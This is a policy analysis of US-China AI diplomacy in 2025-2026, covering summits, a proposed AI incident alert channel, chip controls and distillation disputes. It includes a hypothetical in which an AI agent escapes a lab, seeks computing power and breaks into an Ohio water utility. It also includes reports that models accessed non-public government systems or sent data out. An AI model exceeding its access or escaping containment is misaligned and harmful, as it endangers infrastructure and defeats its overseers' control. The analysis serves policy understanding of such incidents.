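Biden's officials never held a second session with their Chinese counterparts. Biden and Xi themselves reached the most specific result of Biden's last year in office, the Lima understanding on nuclear weapons.

Neither government has fully explained why the Geneva talks lapsed. The American election would have interrupted almost any dialogue, and the new administration had little interest in AI safety at first. The chip controls may also have discouraged Beijing, but they were already in place when Xi agreed to the talks at Woodside, so they do not explain the lapse on their own.

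China's readout of the October 2025 meeting between Trump and Xi in Busan, South Korea, named AI among several possible areas of cooperation. Trump then visited Beijing in May 2026. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on that summit lists an order for 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment, but it does not mention AI. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) says the Beijing and Washington summits together produced an agreement to improve communication on AI risks. The presidents may well have discussed AI in Beijing, but the White House did not present it as an achievement.

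### New York and Washington

The American position had changed by the autumn. On 16 September, Curi and Caputo (2026) reported in *Scoop* that the United States was open to discussing "shared risks" with China. That weekend, Bessent met He Lifeng in New York to prepare for Xi's state visit.

The two governments described the New York talks differently. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported "candid, in-depth and constructive exchanges" during consultations on trade. Sedensky's *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks* (2026) reported that the Americans said they had proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Bessent later said the discussion had covered AI agents that nobody controls and non-state groups that use AI for cyber or biological attacks (Brown, *U.S. to propose emergency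 AI notification system with China*, 2026).

China's commerce ministry called this the countries' first dialogue on AI, Roytburg reported. Officials had already met in Geneva, so it was the first only if the ministry meant the first under Trump. Responsibility had moved from the diplomats and technology specialists who led the Geneva talks to Bessent and He, who also negotiate tariffs. They have easier access to their presidents, but they can also more easily trade an AI promise for something else.

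Trump and Xi talked for about 90 minutes in the Oval Office on 24 September. Stan (2026), in *‘Always under human control’*, quotes the Chinese readout, in which Xi says the two countries should draw on each other's strengths, "not guard against each other". The report that Trump called for more dialogue and cooperation on AI also comes from Chinese officials. The White House had published no readout by the next morning, and Trump's own post that day was about leaving AI "exactly where it is".

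The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September, and China's State Council published its version the next day. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents, as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. The wording is so similar that the negotiators probably agreed on it in advance.

The two governments' accounts differ only slightly. The White House promised the next exchange "by" November 2026, and Beijing promised it "in" November. The White House also announced that the two leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but China's version kept "AI". The difference in terms would matter only if someone later argued that "super intelligence" excluded ordinary models, which seems unlikely.

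Kratsios wrote that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026). Beijing was warmer, calling the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI, as reported in The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, although analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

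### What the dialogue is for

Bessent gave the fullest description of the Super Intelligence Dialogue in a speech in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also expected officials to exchange good practice in testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command.

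EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary did not include those subjects. The omission is significant because testing before release is the part of Bessent's agenda most likely to change what AI companies do. Chinese officials may be willing to discuss it, but they have not publicly committed to it.

### Shenzhen and Miami

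Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asian and Pacific leaders. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called for more communication and coordination to guard against safety risks from AI and keep it under human control. Xinhua's account does not mention the dialogue or the incident channel.

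BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish minimum guardrails for AI safety, but it does not list any. Xinhua's account does not contain the phrase "minimum guardrails", but it reports an agreement to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability" between the countries. The plan could include AI, but Xinhua does not describe its contents.

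It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, and two days before that meeting the governments had not announced a separate date for the exchange. If the presidents' meeting was the promised exchange, it was very short, since they also had trade, Taiwan and Iran to discuss. Officials may have talked for longer in private, but the Chinese readout does not indicate that they did.

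Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. Trade will probably take up much of their time, because they still have to settle a set of tariff cuts and decide what to do about a trade truce that expires on 10 January 2027. *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* (Patrick, 2026) reported in July that Washington had hollowed out the G20's agenda. The United States has also asked the G20 not to govern AI, so any progress on AI in Miami is more likely to come from the two presidents than from the group.

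### An escaped agent in Ohio

Suppose a Chinese laboratory is testing an unreleased AI agent, and a faulty setting gives it access to the internet. It looks for more computing power and breaks into the network of a water company in Ohio, where it takes over several office computers and nearly reaches the pump controls. By the time the laboratory notices, five hours later, American investigators have traced the intrusion to China, and some suspect the Chinese military.

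An OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during an internal training exercise in June 2026, EconoTimes reports. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records.

#### What triggers an alert

The laboratory has to tell its own government, which then has to decide whether to alert Washington. An intrusion into a water system probably meets the test that the Americans proposed in New York, which is whether an incident threatens national security. But nobody has been hurt, and the laboratory may not know how close its agent came to the pumps. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel.

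A high threshold would let officials wait until the agent had done real damage, but neither government is likely to accept a low one, because it would have to tell its main rival how often its companies lose control of their models.

The governments may not agree on which events are dangerous. Brown notes that China's spy chief warned in September about the use of AI for "cognitive" warfare against the government. Beijing might therefore want an alert about a flood of AI-written attacks on the Communist Party, many of which Washington would regard as free speech.

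#### Who receives it

By 17 November, neither government had said who would staff the channel. Bessent negotiated it, but the Treasury does not defend water companies, and an alert from Beijing to a trade official on a Saturday night could wait until Monday.

A cybersecurity or intelligence agency could act sooner, but some of these agencies also hack the other country, so Chinese officials might hesitate to tell them that a laboratory's containment had failed. Reporting the escape of an American model would involve an extra step, because California's law requires large developers to report serious incidents to state officials, who would then have to tell whoever ran the channel.

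#### What the sender must disclose

The water company needs to know which computers the agent is using, how it got in and which passwords it has stolen. It does not need the model's weights or an account of its training, so a short technical message would be enough to help.

Even a short message could contain a secret, though, such as a software flaw that the agent had found and nobody else knew about. Chinese intelligence might want to keep that flaw for its own use. According to EconoTimes, Brookings Institution fellow Kyle Chan thinks cooperation could start with limited technical exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive, but he warns that distrust could hinder it. In the Ohio case, the flaw would be the most sensitive detail and also one of the most useful.

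#### What happens next

Washington then has to decide whether to believe Beijing. A government that wanted to disguise an ordinary cyberattack could blame a runaway agent, so the Americans would want evidence, such as the agent's logs. The two governments have not said whether the sender must shut the agent down, or whether the receiver should delay retaliation while it checks. Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that they lack shared criteria for alerts and a common understanding of how to respond. One side could therefore mistake a technical accident for an attack.

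The rules could be as short as those in a 1971 American-Soviet agreement. Each government promised to notify the other immediately of any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that could lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. The weapon's owner also had to try to make it harmless. An AI version could require each government to alert the other immediately when a model gains unauthorised access to the other country's critical infrastructure, and then to try to shut the model down. This would cover the Ohio case but not every escaped agent.

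Such an agreement would help much less if a criminal in a third country carried out an attack using a Chinese model downloaded from the internet. No Chinese laboratory would be running the model, and Beijing might not know about the attack until it was in the news. Yet this possibility clearly worries Bessent, who told Axios that Chinese models were 80% or 90% as powerful as American ones and that anyone could import them "without guardrails".

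### Chip controls and the talks

Beijing treats access to chips as part of AI governance. The Initiative asks countries not to disrupt the AI supply chain, and in Geneva Chinese officials protested against American restrictions. They argue that they are being asked to help manage the risks of a technology while the United States tries to stop Chinese companies from developing it.

Washington keeps chip controls out of the AI talks. Biden's officials defended the controls as a non-negotiable national security measure. Trump has been more willing to bargain over chips, but not in exchange for safety commitments. In December 2025 he announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China if the US government received 25% of the revenue. The Board of Trade that he and Xi created in May 2026 covers only "non-sensitive goods".

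AI safety and chip controls are not entirely separate subjects. In an interview after Shenzhen, reported by AsiaOne, Bessent said that American laboratories needed to keep their technological lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. On that view, slowing China down is a safety policy, and the chip controls help to carry it out. Beijing could reasonably answer that it cannot discuss AI safety without discussing the controls.

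The controls have also come at awkward times. The Commerce Department issued its October 2023 update four weeks before the Woodside meeting. On 16 November 2026, three days before Shenzhen, it further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said the new measures had curtailed this remote access.

He also said the H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy with a licence, and that Chinese customers had placed few orders. He attributed this to China's effort to build its own chip industry, which he thought was probably many years behind. If he is right, more H200 licences would give Washington little to bargain with. Beijing would want better chips or an end to the controls, and Washington is much less likely to offer either.

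There is a good argument for keeping chips out of the talks. Beijing does not need a reward for warning Washington about a runaway AI agent, because the warning makes retaliation against Beijing less likely. Trading advanced chips for safety promises would also strengthen Chinese AI, and the United States could not yet verify that China was keeping those promises.

### The dispute over copying

In an April 2026 memo, the White House accused Chinese entities of copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. A company can open thousands of accounts under false names, ask an American model millions of questions and train its own model on the answers. Its model gains some of the American model's ability for far less money and computing power than the original developer needed. American officials therefore see distillation as a way around the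 chip controls.

Chinese officials rejected the accusation as another unfair attempt to hold back Chinese companies. Distillation is a common technique that developers often use to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is about permission, since the leading American companies forbid customers to train competing models on their models' outputs. A Chinese developer could reply that American companies trained their models on other people's writing, often without asking. The American companies' position is somewhat inconsistent, but that does not excuse the use of false accounts.

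The dispute complicates the exchange of testing methods that Bessent wants. To explain a test for dangerous abilities, American officials might have to show how a leading model answers hard questions, and anyone trying to copy the model would want those answers. Chinese officials might have to discuss how their companies trained a model, which could provide evidence for the American accusation.

But distillation also creates a safety problem that both governments have reason to discuss. The company that copies a model chooses which answers to train on, so its version can gain much of the original's ability without learning to refuse dangerous requests. If the company publishes the weights, criminals can use the copied model against either country.

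### Can the two countries cooperate narrowly?

The 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union to exchange warnings about nuclear accidents supports Robert Trager's argument that rivals can cooperate on a narrow danger. The two countries reached it during the Vietnam War, when they were arming opposite sides. The United States and its allies also restricted exports of advanced computers to the Soviet bloc throughout the Cold War. Moscow disliked those restrictions but still made the agreement, so export controls do not make cooperation on accidents impossible.

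The comparison has limits. Western controls on computers did not take away the large nuclear arsenal the Soviet Union already had, whereas American chip controls restrict the main input to the technology under discussion, so China has more reason to resent them. Governments also kept nuclear weapons under their own control, but private companies run most advanced AI models and may discover an accident before any official does.

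China's conduct also supports Bill Drexel's doubts. Beijing suspended climate talks with the United States in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control over American arms sales to Taiwan. A crisis line works only if both sides answer it, and in February 2023 China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Washington has also let disputes disrupt diplomacy. It postponed the secretary of state's visit to Beijing over the same balloon.

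So far, the AI talks have not followed this pattern. China agreed to the incident channel while the chip controls were in force, and Xi still called for cooperation on AI safety three days after Washington tightened them. Bessent believes Beijing has become more concerned because it had not realised how powerful its own open models were. He cited an incident in which Kimi, a Chinese model, sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. He may have misjudged Beijing's thinking, but fear of its own models would give China a reason to cooperate that does not depend on American concessions.

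US chip controls have not stopped China from making promises that require little of it, but they may stop it from making more demanding ones, such as a promise to let foreign experts check its models. China would have to reveal what its best laboratories can do to a US government that is openly trying to keep them behind. It would very likely ask for chips in return.

The first real use of the channel would be the best test of narrow cooperation. The evidence for cooperation would be strong if one government reported an accident involving its own country's model before journalists found out, and the other used the information to limit the damage without retaliating. It would be strongest if this happened during a quarrel over chips or Taiwan. Drexel's view would look much more convincing if Beijing suspended the channel after the next round of export controls, or if a serious accident came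 to light and the responsible government had never sent an alert.

The two governments could learn more by sending regular test messages and rehearsing a case like the one in Ohio than by relying on silence, which alone would prove little because there might have been nothing serious to report. Washington and Moscow tested their Cold War hotline every hour.
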